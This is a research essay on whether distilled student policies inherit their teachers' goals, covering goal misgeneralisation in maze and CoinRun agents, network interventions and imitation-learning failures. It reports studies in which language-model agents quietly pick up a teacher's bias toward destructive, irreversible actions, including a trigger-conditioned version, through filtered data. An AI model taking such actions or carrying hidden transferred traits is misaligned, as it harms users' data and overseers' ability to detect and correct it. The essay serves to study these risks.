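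*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a system's internals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* is less pessimistic, saying that behavioural experiments can in principle identify a goal, but only if the agent is fully observable, pursues its goal optimally and generalizes perfectly, and if the observer can design the environments. Toy mazes offer full observability and control over the environments, but trained mice only approximate optimal pursuit and perfect generalization. A study of inheritance, however, only has to establish whether a student and its teacher get similar results on the same test, and whether other students get different ones. This requires less than an objective measure of goals.

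### What the CoinRun agent was after

Even when a policy is clearly competent, several goals may fit its behaviour. The CoinRun agent mostly ignored the coin, but it could have been trying either to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the agent went through it every time, which favours the first goal.

Another part of the same network gave evidence that the agent was pursuing the wall. The agent learned by an *actor-critic* method, in which the network has two outputs. The actor gives the probability of each move, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. The training algorithm uses that estimate to judge the actor's moves, but the critic never chooses a move. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The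 estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and the agent then went through it.

A researcher who inferred the teacher's goal from its critic would conclude that it was "reach the wall", while one who watched its moves would conclude that it was "go right". The moves are the better guide for distillation because the student learns to imitate them. A student that went through the wall would be behaving like its teacher, even though the teacher's critic assigned the wall a higher value.

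### When a goal is also a habit

The permeable wall doesn't show whether the CoinRun agent has a goal at all. "Get as far right as possible" is a goal, while "press right, and jump when something is in the way" is a habit, and both take the agent through the wall. A student that had copied only the habit would therefore look the same as one that had inherited the goal.

The agents-and-devices test does not settle such a case either. Suppose a walker takes ten steps to the right along an empty corridor, and only one of $N$ equally weighted targets lies that way. From the two formulas above, the ratio of the agent explanation to the device explanation is about

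$$\frac{(n+2)(n+3)}{6N}$$

With $n=10$ and four possible targets, the odds favor the agent explanation by 6.5 to 1. With 100 possible targets, they favor the device explanation by nearly 4 to 1. The walker behaves the same way in both cases, so the difference comes from how many targets the experimenter lists. Stronger evidence has to come from better levels.

What must those levels contain? Write $c(s)$ for the part of a situation $s$ that a habit responds to, such as the cell ahead and the last move, and $A^*_g(s)$ for the best moves towards a goal $g$. A habit can imitate the goal perfectly if, for each value of $c$, there is one move that is always among the best. The levels rule out every habit of this kind if, for at least one value $k$,

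$$\bigcap_{s\,:\,c(s)=k}A^*_g(s)=\varnothing$$

To distinguish a goal from a habit, we need places where the habit produces the same move but the goal requires different ones. To distinguish two goals, $g$ and $h$, we need a situation $s$ where no move is among the best for both, so that $A^*_g(s)\cap A^*_h(s)=\varnothing$. An example is a fork with the cheese down one branch and the corner down the other.

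Varying the starting position can reveal that a policy has memorised a sequence of moves, but it may not reveal that a policy has only learned to go up and right. In an open room, the shortest route to the top-right corner uses only those two moves, wherever the mouse starts. The experimenter also needs walls that force the mouse to go left or down before it can reach the corner. In CoinRun, the equivalent would be a level in which the agent has to double back to the left to reach the end.

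The experimenter should also vary the location of the proxy object. A mouse that seeks the dish should go toward it whichever side it is on, even if the floor immediately ahead looks the same. Moving the dish also distinguishes a mouse that seeks the dish from one that seeks the dish's usual location. A corner can't move within its maze, but the experimenter can shrink the maze so that the corner appears in a different part of the picture.

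### Ranking objects by choice

Brown and Young used choices between objects to measure preferences without specifying a proxy goal beforehand. Their agents learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in 8-by-8 mazes. Twelve agents trained in one stage, each with a different object. Another 96 trained in two stages, for example learning to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross. The main analysis covers these 108 agents.

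After training, each agent faced all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that it had never seen. Brown and Young ran 100 episodes per pair and recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They then gave every object an Elo score, as in chess ratings. If $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the scores of two objects, the predicted probability that the agent chooses $A$ is

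$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 200 points predicts that the agent will choose $A$ about 76% of the time. If an agent usually chose $A$ over $B$, $B$ over $C$ and $C$ over $A$, no set of scores could fit its choices.

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This is an average over about 300 agents, including those trained with distracting objects in the maze. Training did not require the agents to have consistent preferences among unfamiliar objects, so the result is good evidence that their choices follow a stable order. It is weaker evidence that they have goals in any richer sense, since a simple habit of approaching whatever stands out most would also produce an orderly ranking. The method is well suited to students because an experimenter could rank the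 objects for a teacher and its student and compare the whole lists, which is more informative than a single choice between cheese and dish.

The rankings also showed that old goals persist. The agent that trained on the blue diamond and then the red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded it for either. When two stages shared a feature, the agent preferred that feature more strongly and learned less about the new one. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than one that trained only on the red cross.

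Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. In a simplified version that treats all features alike, a stage of training changes the list of feature values $w$ to

$$w'=w+\frac{v^*-\phi\cdot w}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}\,\phi$$

Here $\phi$ has a 1 for each feature of the training object and a 0 for the rest, and $v^*$ is the value at which learning stops. Take $v^*=1$ and start from zero. Training on a red diamond gives 0.5 each to "red" and "diamond". If the next training object is a red cross, its value starts at 0.5, and training divides the missing 0.5 equally between its two features. "Red" rises to 0.75 and "diamond" stays at 0.5. "Cross" gets only 0.25, instead of the 0.5 it would have had without the earlier training on the red diamond.

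The full model, in which some features are learned faster than others, identified the preferred object in about 88% of pairs. A version that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explains little of the differences between agents. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), and used one kind of network and one learning algorithm.

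If a student starts from a network that has already learned to pursue a goal, it may keep that goal even after learning to imitate the teacher. Starting students from random weights avoids confusing an earlier goal with one inherited from the teacher.

### Colour, shape and chance

Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. But in Langosco and colleagues' yellow-line maze, the agent went for the yellow gem instead of the red line, which looked like a preference for colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents to investigate that result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

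In the original maze, the program shrinks each picture from 512 to 64 pixels a side before the network receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line vanish in about half and the gem in about a fifth. The agent may often have chosen the gem because it couldn't see the line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a 5-by-5 maze with clearly visible objects and no dead ends. They measured skill by how many steps an agent took to reach either object, which averaged about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for a random one. An agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so they counted reaching an object first in 80% of runs as a full preference for it.

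One hundred agents learned to reach a yellow line in training runs that differed only in the random seed. When offered a red line or a yellow gem, most agents chose the gem, as in the original experiment. But when the line was green, many chose the line.

They propose that the agents were using neither colour nor shape as people understand them. The network receives each picture as three grids of brightness, for red, green and blue, and yellow is bright in both the red and green grids. During training, an agent can therefore find the yellow line using either grid, and which one it uses is arbitrary. On a black background, an agent that relies on the green grid can't detect a red line, so it goes for the yellow gem, which looks to a person like a preference for yellow.

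If this is right, agents that choose a green line over a red one should also choose a yellow gem over a red line. They tended to, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. This supports the explanation but leaves much unexplained. An agent that relies on the green grid can see both a green line and a yellow gem, so its choice between them must depend on something else, possibly shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only one grid is useful. These agents still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers say they do not know why.

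Chance also produced some very unusual agents. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A researcher who used that agent as a teacher and assumed it was typical would misjudge what its students had inherited. Each teacher therefore needs its own test. Even then, a difference between one teacher and one student may only reflect the usual variation between seeds.

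The disagreement over colour and shape probably has several causes. In the original maze an object could cover as little as one pixel, which leaves almost no shape to learn, whereas Brown and Young gave each square 16 by 16 pixels. The background colour may also matter. Brown and Young's mazes have black walls, so the floor is presumably lighter. On a white floor, a red object and a blue one would both appear as dark shapes in the green grid, so an agent could recognise a familiar shape in a new colour. On Ramanauskas and Şimşek's black background, changing an object's colour could make it disappear from the grid that the agent used.

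The particular shape also affects which feature an agent prefers. Brown and Young's agent that trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the one that trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Averaging over four shapes can hide such differences, as can testing with only a line and a gem. These results give no general rule for predicting a student's goal. A student that sees different pictures from those its teacher saw, or has a different kind of network, may favour a different feature for reasons unrelated to inheritance.

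### Looking for goals inside the network

Researchers can also look for a goal in the policy itself. The most direct way is to use a policy people can read. The agent in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* is a decision tree, a set of branching yes-or-no questions, and the tree that solved the randomised lava levels remained readable. Most teachers and students are neural networks, so researchers have to change something inside the network and see how the behaviour changes.

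In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this with one of Langosco and colleagues' mice, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right five-by-five region. They first tested it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the top right, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

Mini and colleagues could predict the mouse's choice at the fork 82.4% of the time from three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. Straight-line distance still mattered after they allowed for the number of steps to the cheese, which suggests that cheese just behind a wall attracts the mouse even if the route to it is long. They conclude that the network controlling the mouse has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues.

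About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels seemed to track the cheese. When the activity in those channels was replaced with activity recorded in a maze where the cheese was in a different place, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in only 11%. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

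They could also redirect the mouse without retraining the network. Raising one of 32,768 activation values often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze. But they had only partial control. Squares far from the usual route to the top right were harder to reach. Moving the real cheese also worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they had not found.

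Other edits worked in only one direction. Mini and colleagues recorded how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference from the network's activity made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar edit for the top-right corner worked only by addition. If the network stored its goal as a single adjustable setting, adding and subtracting should both have worked.

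One could run the same replacement experiment on a distilled student. If changing the student's cheese-tracking activity redirected the student as it did the teacher, that would be evidence that the student steers by the cheese and has not merely memorised moves. A negative result would be weaker evidence against this, because a student trained from random weights could track the cheese through different channels.

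## The view that students inherit the teacher's goal

The case for inheritance starts from the idea that an imitator has to work out where its teacher is heading. Applied to the mouse, the argument has four steps:

1. The teacher competently pursues a target in mazes that it has never seen.
2. The student makes the same moves as the teacher in mazes that neither has seen.
3. To make those moves, the student has to compute what the teacher computes, which is where the target is and how to get there.
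4. A mouse that works out where a target is, finds a route and takes it is pursuing that target.

If all four are true, the student has the teacher's goal.

The claim that the student must compute a target and a route rests mainly on the lack of an obvious alternative. Memorising every maze is infeasible, since even a board of 100 squares allows $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, arrangements of walls. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) also supports this view. It proves that any agent able to generalise to multi-step goal-directed tasks must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and it shows how to extract that model from the agent's policy. A competent student has therefore probably learned something about how mazes work. But knowing which squares connect to which is equally useful for reaching the cheese and for reaching the corner, so the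 theorem doesn't show which of the two is the student's target.

The weakest step is the assumption that the student matches its teacher in new mazes. Training gives some reason to expect this when the cheese is still in the corner, but none when it has moved. A student that locates the cheese and goes to it will match a corner-seeking teacher in every maze with the cheese in the corner, including new ones, but will behave differently once the cheese is elsewhere. The argument makes it likely that a capable student pursues some goal, but not that this goal is the teacher's.

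It is also unclear whether the goal belongs to the student or only to the teacher. Suppose someone retrains the teacher to seek the cheese. If the teacher is still labelling the student's moves in training, the student will start going to the cheese too, and it seems more accurate to say that it follows the teacher than that it ever had the corner as its goal. Once its training has ended, the student will keep going to the corner whatever the teacher does. Inheritance in the sense that matters here concerns the student after training.

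### A better imitator

One reply to the prediction argument is that imitators can be goal-directed but don't pursue the goal as the original does. More ability makes the teacher better at reaching the corner, but as far as the student's training is concerned, more ability should only make the student better at imitating the teacher as it was.

A student that has inherited the teacher's goal can be told apart from one that only imitates the teacher by how it handles the teacher's mistakes. Suppose the teacher consistently takes 25 steps to reach the corner in a certain kind of maze where 20 would be enough. A student that had inherited the goal, and was capable enough to improve on the teacher, would find the 20-step route, while a perfect imitator would take 25. This test only works with systematic mistakes. If the teacher's detours are random, a student that always makes the move it rates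 most probable will drop many of them, so it will seem to pursue the corner more strongly than its teacher without any change of goal.

This reply is right about what imitation rewards, but it leaves most of the problem in the mouse example, because a student that goes to the corner exactly as well as its teacher still ignores the cheese. The reply implies only a limit on how much better than its teacher the student could become at pursuing the wrong goal. That limit is more reassuring when the teacher is a person and the imitator is far more capable.

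One commenter on a forum post by the pseudonymous writer gwern took a position in between, arguing that a model trained to predict recorded behaviour becomes somewhat goal-directed because it has to simulate a goal-directed agent to predict well. It becomes less goal-directed than a model trained by repeatedly reinforcing its own outputs, because prediction mostly rewards covering all the possibilities. The gap between the two kinds of training could be small in a maze, where there may be few possibilities to cover because a well-trained mouse nearly always does the same thing at a given fork.

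### Traits in unrelated data

If the teacher's moves fit both the cheese and the corner, something else has to push the student towards the teacher's goal. One candidate is *subliminal learning*, an effect found in language models, in which a student acquires a trait of its teacher from data with no apparent connection to that trait.

Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical case. A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, tells the teacher that it is obsessed with cats. The teacher then continues lists of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. A student trained only on those lists sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal ("Purrfect! Cats, of course!"). Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in an open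 model, Qwen2.5-7B. The effect also occurs with program code, and it can pass on misaligned behaviour.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that suggests why. As restated in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), if a student and teacher start from the same weights, one small enough gradient step on any teacher output, whatever its content, necessarily moves the student towards the teacher.

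A short calculation shows where this comes from. Let both networks start from weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's training have changed them by a small amount $\Delta$. On an input $x$, the teacher's output then differs from the starting network's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes a gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights change by

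$$\delta=\eta J^{\top}J\Delta,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student's change can never point away from the teacher's change. To this approximation, it has a component towards the teacher unless the teacher's training left the output on $x$ unchanged.

A student can move towards the teacher's weights without acquiring all of the teacher's behaviour. Suppose the teacher and student are both models that output $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and start with weights $(0,0)$. Training takes the teacher to $(1,1)$. The student then trains on the single input $(2,1)$, for which the teacher outputs 3, and gradient descent takes it to $(1.2,\,0.6)$. On the input $(0,1)$, which the student never trained on, its output rises from 0 to 0.6, closer to the teacher's output of 1, which is a simple example of subliminal learning. But on the input $(1,-1)$, the teacher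 and the starting model both output 0, while the student now outputs 0.6, so training has moved the student further from the teacher on that input even though its weights are much closer to the teacher's overall.

The shared start matters because the calculation uses the same $J$ for both networks. In a deep network, $J$ depends on the weights, and a weight that helps detect cheese in one network may do something unrelated in another that began from different random values. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a student with its own random start. It may also not apply to a reinforcement-learning teacher, because the approximation holds only for small changes and 200 million steps of training can move a network far from its starting weights.

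### A single added direction

The theorem explains why the weights move, but not why the result should be a love of cats in particular. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace most of the effect to one *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers that someone can add to a network's internal activity to change its behaviour. They computed the teacher's vector by averaging over many prompts:

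$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[h(\text{trait prompt},x)-h(\text{neutral prompt},x)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the activity inside the original model as it processes a prompt. The student's vector is the average change in this activity from the original model to the student when both receive the neutral prompt. The two vectors came to point in similar directions as training went on. But for students trained on number lists from a teacher with a neutral prompt, the similarity stayed at about 0.1 (1 means the same direction).

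Blank and colleagues then intervened on both the teacher and the students. When they removed the teacher's vector while it wrote the number lists, but kept the cat prompt, the students acquired almost none of the trait. When they dropped the prompt and added only the vector, the students acquired the trait. Undoing the change along the student's own vector removed more than half of the trait. These results are strong evidence that the vector causes the transfer, although some of the trait evidently lies outside it.

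The account also predicts which traits will fail to transfer. In tests of 16 animals, a preference for an animal did not pass to students if adding that animal's vector directly to the original model failed to change its preferences. In Qwen2.5-7B, these animals included raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs. Students also learned random vectors with no recognisable meaning, but showed no trait as a result. Traits fail to pass between different models for a similar reason, because a direction that represents cats in one model does not represent them in another. Vectors from the model OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's number lists, when they should have helped if the two models shared the relevant directions.

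Subliminal learning depends heavily on how the student is trained. Blank and colleagues found it only with *low-rank* training (usually called LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them. When they trained all the weights, students still partly learned the vector, though less consistently, and did not acquire the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* states the same objection more bluntly in its title. Plain gradient descent also failed to produce the effect, because a few parameters with very large gradients drowned out the signal. The effect needed an optimiser such as Adam that rescales the step for each parameter. People normally train all the weights of small maze networks, which is a reason to expect less subliminal learning there.

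Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tend to attribute failed transfer more to the student's training than to the data. They show that, in theory, enough of the teacher's responses identify its prompt, because no other prompt predicts them as well if the original model's weights stay fixed. In 18 of 20 attempts, their search method recovered a prompt that named the right animal. It also worked on some data from which students had learned nothing. When they changed the training, for instance by adjusting only the vectors that represent each incoming token, the effect appeared in students of models that had previously shown none.

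So a student may fail to inherit a trait that is present in its training data. However, the theory assumes that the base model is known and that the teacher differs from it only in its prompt. An experimenter with a maze network also has no list of candidate goals written out in words.

### Agents that learned to delete

Having a favourite animal is very different from having a goal. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) studies something closer to a goal, using language-model agents that choose between actions such as archiving a file and deleting it.

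They trained a teacher, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, on 150 tasks for which deletion was the right answer. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for harmless jobs such as listing directories or generating reports. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns, including forms of "delete", "remove", "purge" and "clean". They trained the student, another copy of the same base model, on the remaining plans. They then tested it on 100 tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which both destructive and reversible actions were plausible.

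*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* reports that the student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of 1,500 trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. An earlier abstract reported 100% and 5%. Dang and colleagues say the effects are smaller than in their initial evaluation, which used only 20 tasks. The revised figure is the one to use, but it is an average of three very different training runs, at 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%.

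Some of the increase does not come from the teacher's bias. Dang and colleagues trained control students from two other teachers, one trained on random harmless tasks and one on the original 150 tasks with every destructive tool replaced by a reversible one. They also ran a version of the test in which the agent could look up information before acting and its actions took effect.

| Llama 8B model | Destructive choice first, single turn | Destructive choice first, several turns | Episodes ending in destruction |
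|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion-biased teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

In the single-turn test, students of harmless teachers also became more destructive, apparently because the short plans taught them to commit to one action immediately. Most of this increase disappeared when the students could investigate first. The student of the biased teacher remained 20 percentage points more destructive than the student of the reversible-action teacher, which is the best evidence in the study that a student learned something specific to its teacher.

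It is unclear how the bias passed from teacher to student. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans and almost none of the control teachers' plans, so the selection of surviving tasks might have conveyed information about the bias. But larger models kept most of their data and still showed transfer. A second check by another language model found one more destructive plan among 1,200, and removing it did not reduce the effect. The visible actions in the surviving plans were, if anything, milder than those in the control data, so a student that only copied them should have become more cautious.

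### Does the student need the teacher's starting weights?

If the theorem explains the deletion results, transfer should depend on the teacher and student sharing a base model. Dang and colleagues tried five pairings in the single-turn test, with three training runs for each.

| Teacher | Student | Original model | Distilled student | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Llama 8B | 1.2% | 35.5% | 34.3 |
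| Llama 3B | Llama 3B | 3.6% | 10.7% | 7.1 |
| Llama 8B | Llama 3B | 3.6% | 16.6% | 13.0 |
| Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 1.2% | 16.0% | 14.8 |
| Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | 16.2% | 25.5% | 9.3 |

The largest and smallest gains both came from pairs with the same starting weights. The student of the random-task teacher gained 15.2 points, more than any of the other four pairings, even though its teacher had no deletion bias to pass on. That control used Llama 8B for both teacher and student, so it isn't an exact comparison for the other pairings, but it makes the single-turn results weak evidence of transfer between different models.

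Results from other settings are less clear. In the test with several turns, the 8B controls stayed close to the original model. A 3B student of the 8B teacher chose destruction first in 31.3% of trials, compared with 12.4% for the original 3B model. In a test with shell commands, the bias was a preference for `chmod`, which changes a file's permissions, over other commands that would work. A Qwen student of a Llama teacher used `chmod` first in 45% of cases, up from zero. That test ran each of 20 tasks only once, and its only control student was a Llama model.

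Hu and colleagues also note recent work in which traits did pass between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions. Broad answers give a teacher more chances to reveal its trait in ways that any student could pick up, so ordinary learning may explain these cases better than shared weights do. On balance, starting from the same weights seems to help but not to be strictly necessary. The one pairing for which Dang and colleagues ran proper controls had the same starting weights, so their results don't show how much of that gap would remain without them.

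### From a trait to a goal

A mouse might need more than these students got to inherit its teacher's goal. Langosco and colleagues use "goal" for behaviour that optimises, not just for an end state the agent happens to reach. A corner-seeking mouse turns left or right at each fork depending on where the corner is. A preference for deletion could be much simpler, just a constant tendency towards one kind of action.

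The deletion students look more like the second. When a prompt forbade destruction, they acted destructively on 0–3% of trials in nearly every condition, with one exception at 14.1%. Their default had changed, but explicit instructions mostly overrode it. Dang and colleagues did not test whether a student would work around an obstacle to delete the file, which would be the closest equivalent to moving the walls of a maze.

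One teacher learned a conditional bias, a preference for destruction when a trigger phrase was present. In its three training runs, it was destructive in 18%, 35% and 64% of trials with the phrase and about 6–12% without it. Its students inherited none of this difference. Pursuing a goal is also conditional, since the right move depends on where the target is, so the result counts against the inheritance view. It isn't decisive, because the teacher was destructive on only half its training examples and had learned the behaviour less firmly.

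The steering-vector account suggests why conditions might be harder to pass on. A steering vector adds the same pattern to the network's activity in every situation, and a constant push towards "up" and "right" would produce a habit rather than a goal. However, the fixed pattern that drew Mini and colleagues' mouse to the top right worked because the network could already find its way there. A similar push could make a student that had learned to track both the corner and the cheese favour the corner. The student would still have to learn navigation from the teacher's moves.

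Egan and colleagues also distinguish a trait that is incidental to the training task, as a love of cats is to continuing a list of numbers, from one that is instrumental to it. To find hidden traits, they compare the changes that several datasets from one teacher make to a model's weights, looking for a component shared by all the changes while the skills vary. This method can fail if a skill depends on the trait.

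They think such dependence unlikely for preferences and personas. For the mouse it is almost certain, since the teacher solves the maze by heading for the corner. A student easily learns some goal, because it needs one to match the teacher's moves. But heading for the cheese would match those moves equally well on the training levels, and the student's inductive bias may favour the cheese. Any subliminal pull towards the corner has to compete with that bias, whereas a student trained on lists of numbers can pick up a love of cats without a competing preference from the data.

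### What inheritance predicts in new mazes

On distinguishing levels, the inheritance view predicts that students of a corner-seeking teacher will go competently to the corner and leave the cheese. That result alone would be weak evidence for the view, since reward-trained mice do the same. A stronger test compares these students with those of a cheese-seeking teacher. Even if both teachers demonstrate only in mazes with the cheese in the corner, the view predicts that when the cheese moves, the first teacher's students will go to the corner and the second's to the cheese.

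The prediction argument gives no reason to expect this separation, because both students can predict their teachers perfectly in training with either target. It implies separation once the demonstrations include enough distinguishing levels for the teachers' moves to differ. Subliminal learning would produce at least some separation without those levels, and more if the student starts from the same random weights as its teacher did. An experimenter can save those weights before training the teacher and give them to only one group of students. If the students separate equally well in both groups, shared weights are not the cause.

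The inheritance view also makes a more detailed prediction for a teacher with a mixed goal, such as Mini and colleagues' mouse, which went for the cheese in some mazes and the top right in others. A student that inherited this goal should reach the cheese about as often as the teacher and, more importantly, in mostly the same mazes. A student that reached the cheese equally often but in different mazes would have matched the teacher's score while following some other rule.

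## The view that students copy surface behaviour

A student may also reach neither the corner nor the cheese. If cloning passes on a teacher's moves but no goal, students of corner-seeking and cheese-seeking teachers should both get lost in unfamiliar mazes, and comparing where they end up would reveal little.

The best argument for this view is based on the loss, which depends only on the probabilities that the student gives to the teacher's moves in recorded states, not on where those moves lead. Suppose the student gives the teacher's move a probability of 0.6 both in an open room, where the alternative move is an equally short way to the corner, and at a fork, where the alternative leads into a long dead end. The loss is 0.51 in both places. A mouse trained on reward would lose no reward by choosing the alternative in the room, but would lose a lot by choosing it at the fork.

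Any rule that reproduces the recorded moves achieves a low loss, whether or not it steers towards a destination. Research on imitation, much of it on driving and simulated robots, has found several ways in which students learn rules that don't steer towards one.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a student picks a wrong move 1% of the time. Over 100 steps, the chance that it makes no error at all is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. What happens after the first error depends on whether the student can recover. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, describe the bad case, in which the student is completely lost from then on. With an error rate of $\epsilon$ and a run of $T$ steps, the expected number of lost steps is

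$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\,\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$$

Each term multiplies the chance that the first error comes at step $t$ by the number of steps left, including that step. For $\epsilon=0.01$ and $T=100$ the sum is about 37, although a student that recovered at once would make only one wrong move on average. Longer runs are disproportionately worse, since going from 10 steps to 20 raises the expected loss from 0.5 steps to 2.0, nearly fourfold. This pattern underlies the worst-case result in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) that a cloned policy's shortfall can grow with the square of the length of the run.

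In a maze, recovery should be easy. A wrong step takes the mouse at most one square further from its target, so it adds at most two moves, one out and one back. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) restates a theorem that covers this case. If a wrong move never adds more than $u$ moves for a mouse that then plays like the teacher, the student's total shortfall is at most $uT\epsilon$, which here is $2\times100\times0.01$, or two moves. This bound requires the 1% error rate to hold in the places that the student itself gets into as well. A student that can find the corner from any square meets that condition, but one that has learned only what to do along the teacher's routes does not. Recovery is harder in CoinRun, where a mistimed jump can end the run.

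Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method of learning from a fixed number of runs can keep the student's error from growing with the square of the run length, even if the student can ask the teacher for advice as it goes. The student has no information about what the teacher would do in states that never came up. But their setting treats every state as separate, so nothing learned in one applies to another. A neural network can apply what it learned in one maze to a similar one, and the theorem doesn't cover how well it will do this.

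Other theoretical results are more favourable to cloning in small games. Errors compound less when the student chooses from a short list of moves than when it sets continuous quantities, such as the force on a robot's joint. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes errors that can grow exponentially in the continuous case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that, with the logarithmic loss cloning normally uses, the student's shortfall in reward need not grow with the length of the run if the teacher is deterministic and the total reward is bounded. Spencer and colleagues say that cloning is easiest when the student's network can represent the teacher's policy exactly, as a student with the same architecture can. They found that plain cloning did very well on the benchmarks then in common use. Compounding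 error alone is therefore unlikely to make a student fail in a small maze with short routes.

### Right moves for the wrong reason

A student can also match its teacher's recorded moves almost perfectly by relying on something that merely accompanies them. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a network that learns to drive from pictures of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recorded driver's braking well. But when the network drives, the light stays off until the network itself brakes, so it doesn't stop for a pedestrian.

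A test for this *causal confusion* used networks of identical design, trained on the same recordings of several control tasks and Atari games. One version also received the previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number in the picture. Both versions predicted the teacher's moves in unseen recordings almost perfectly. With more recordings, the version without the previous action approached the teacher's score. The other version needed many more recordings to do as well, or never did. In Pong, it played worse even though it predicted the teacher's moves better.

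de Haan and colleagues also reproduce another group's results from a realistic driving game, in which one network received the car's recent path and the other did not. The network with the path had a lower prediction error on held-out recordings (0.834 against 0.989). On the road it covered 145 units of distance against 269, and it needed more than twice as many interventions, 2.94 against 1.30. An experimenter who judged these students by how closely they matched the teacher would have picked the wrong one.

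Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal explanation. Nothing relevant is hidden from the student in these experiments, so with unlimited recordings that covered every situation, cloning would recover the teacher's policy. They attribute the failure to feedback. The student's mistakes change its own later inputs, so after braking by mistake, it receives inputs that lead it to keep braking. The dispute matters for choosing a remedy, but it matters less for the corner-seeking mouse, because recordings made only with the cheese in the corner can't cover every situation, however many there are.

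Causal confusion doesn't always leave a student without a goal. The cheese correlates with the corner-seeking teacher's moves, much as the brake light correlates with braking. A student that relied on the cheese would have learned a different goal from its teacher's, but it would still be good at finding cheese. The surface view requires the student to rely on a correlate that doesn't lead it towards any particular place, such as its own last move.

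That correlate is common enough to have a name, the *copycat problem*. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, illustrate it with a car waiting at a red light. The driver brakes at every step until the light turns green and accelerates at every step afterwards. Repeating the previous action matches the driver at every step except the one where the light changes, so a student that follows this rule never starts moving.

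They looked for the problem in six simulated robot tasks, with students that received the current observation and the one before. For both teacher and student, they trained a separate small network to predict the next action from the previous nine actions alone. The students' actions were easier to predict in all six tasks. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, the prediction error was 0.00860 for the teacher and 0.00107 for the student. In Half-Cheetah, it was 0.0981 for the teacher and 0.0297 for the student. The more predictable students also tended to earn less reward, and some Half-Cheetah students never started moving. This is hard to explain without copying, although the predictability alone could come from students smoothing out random variation in the teacher's movements.

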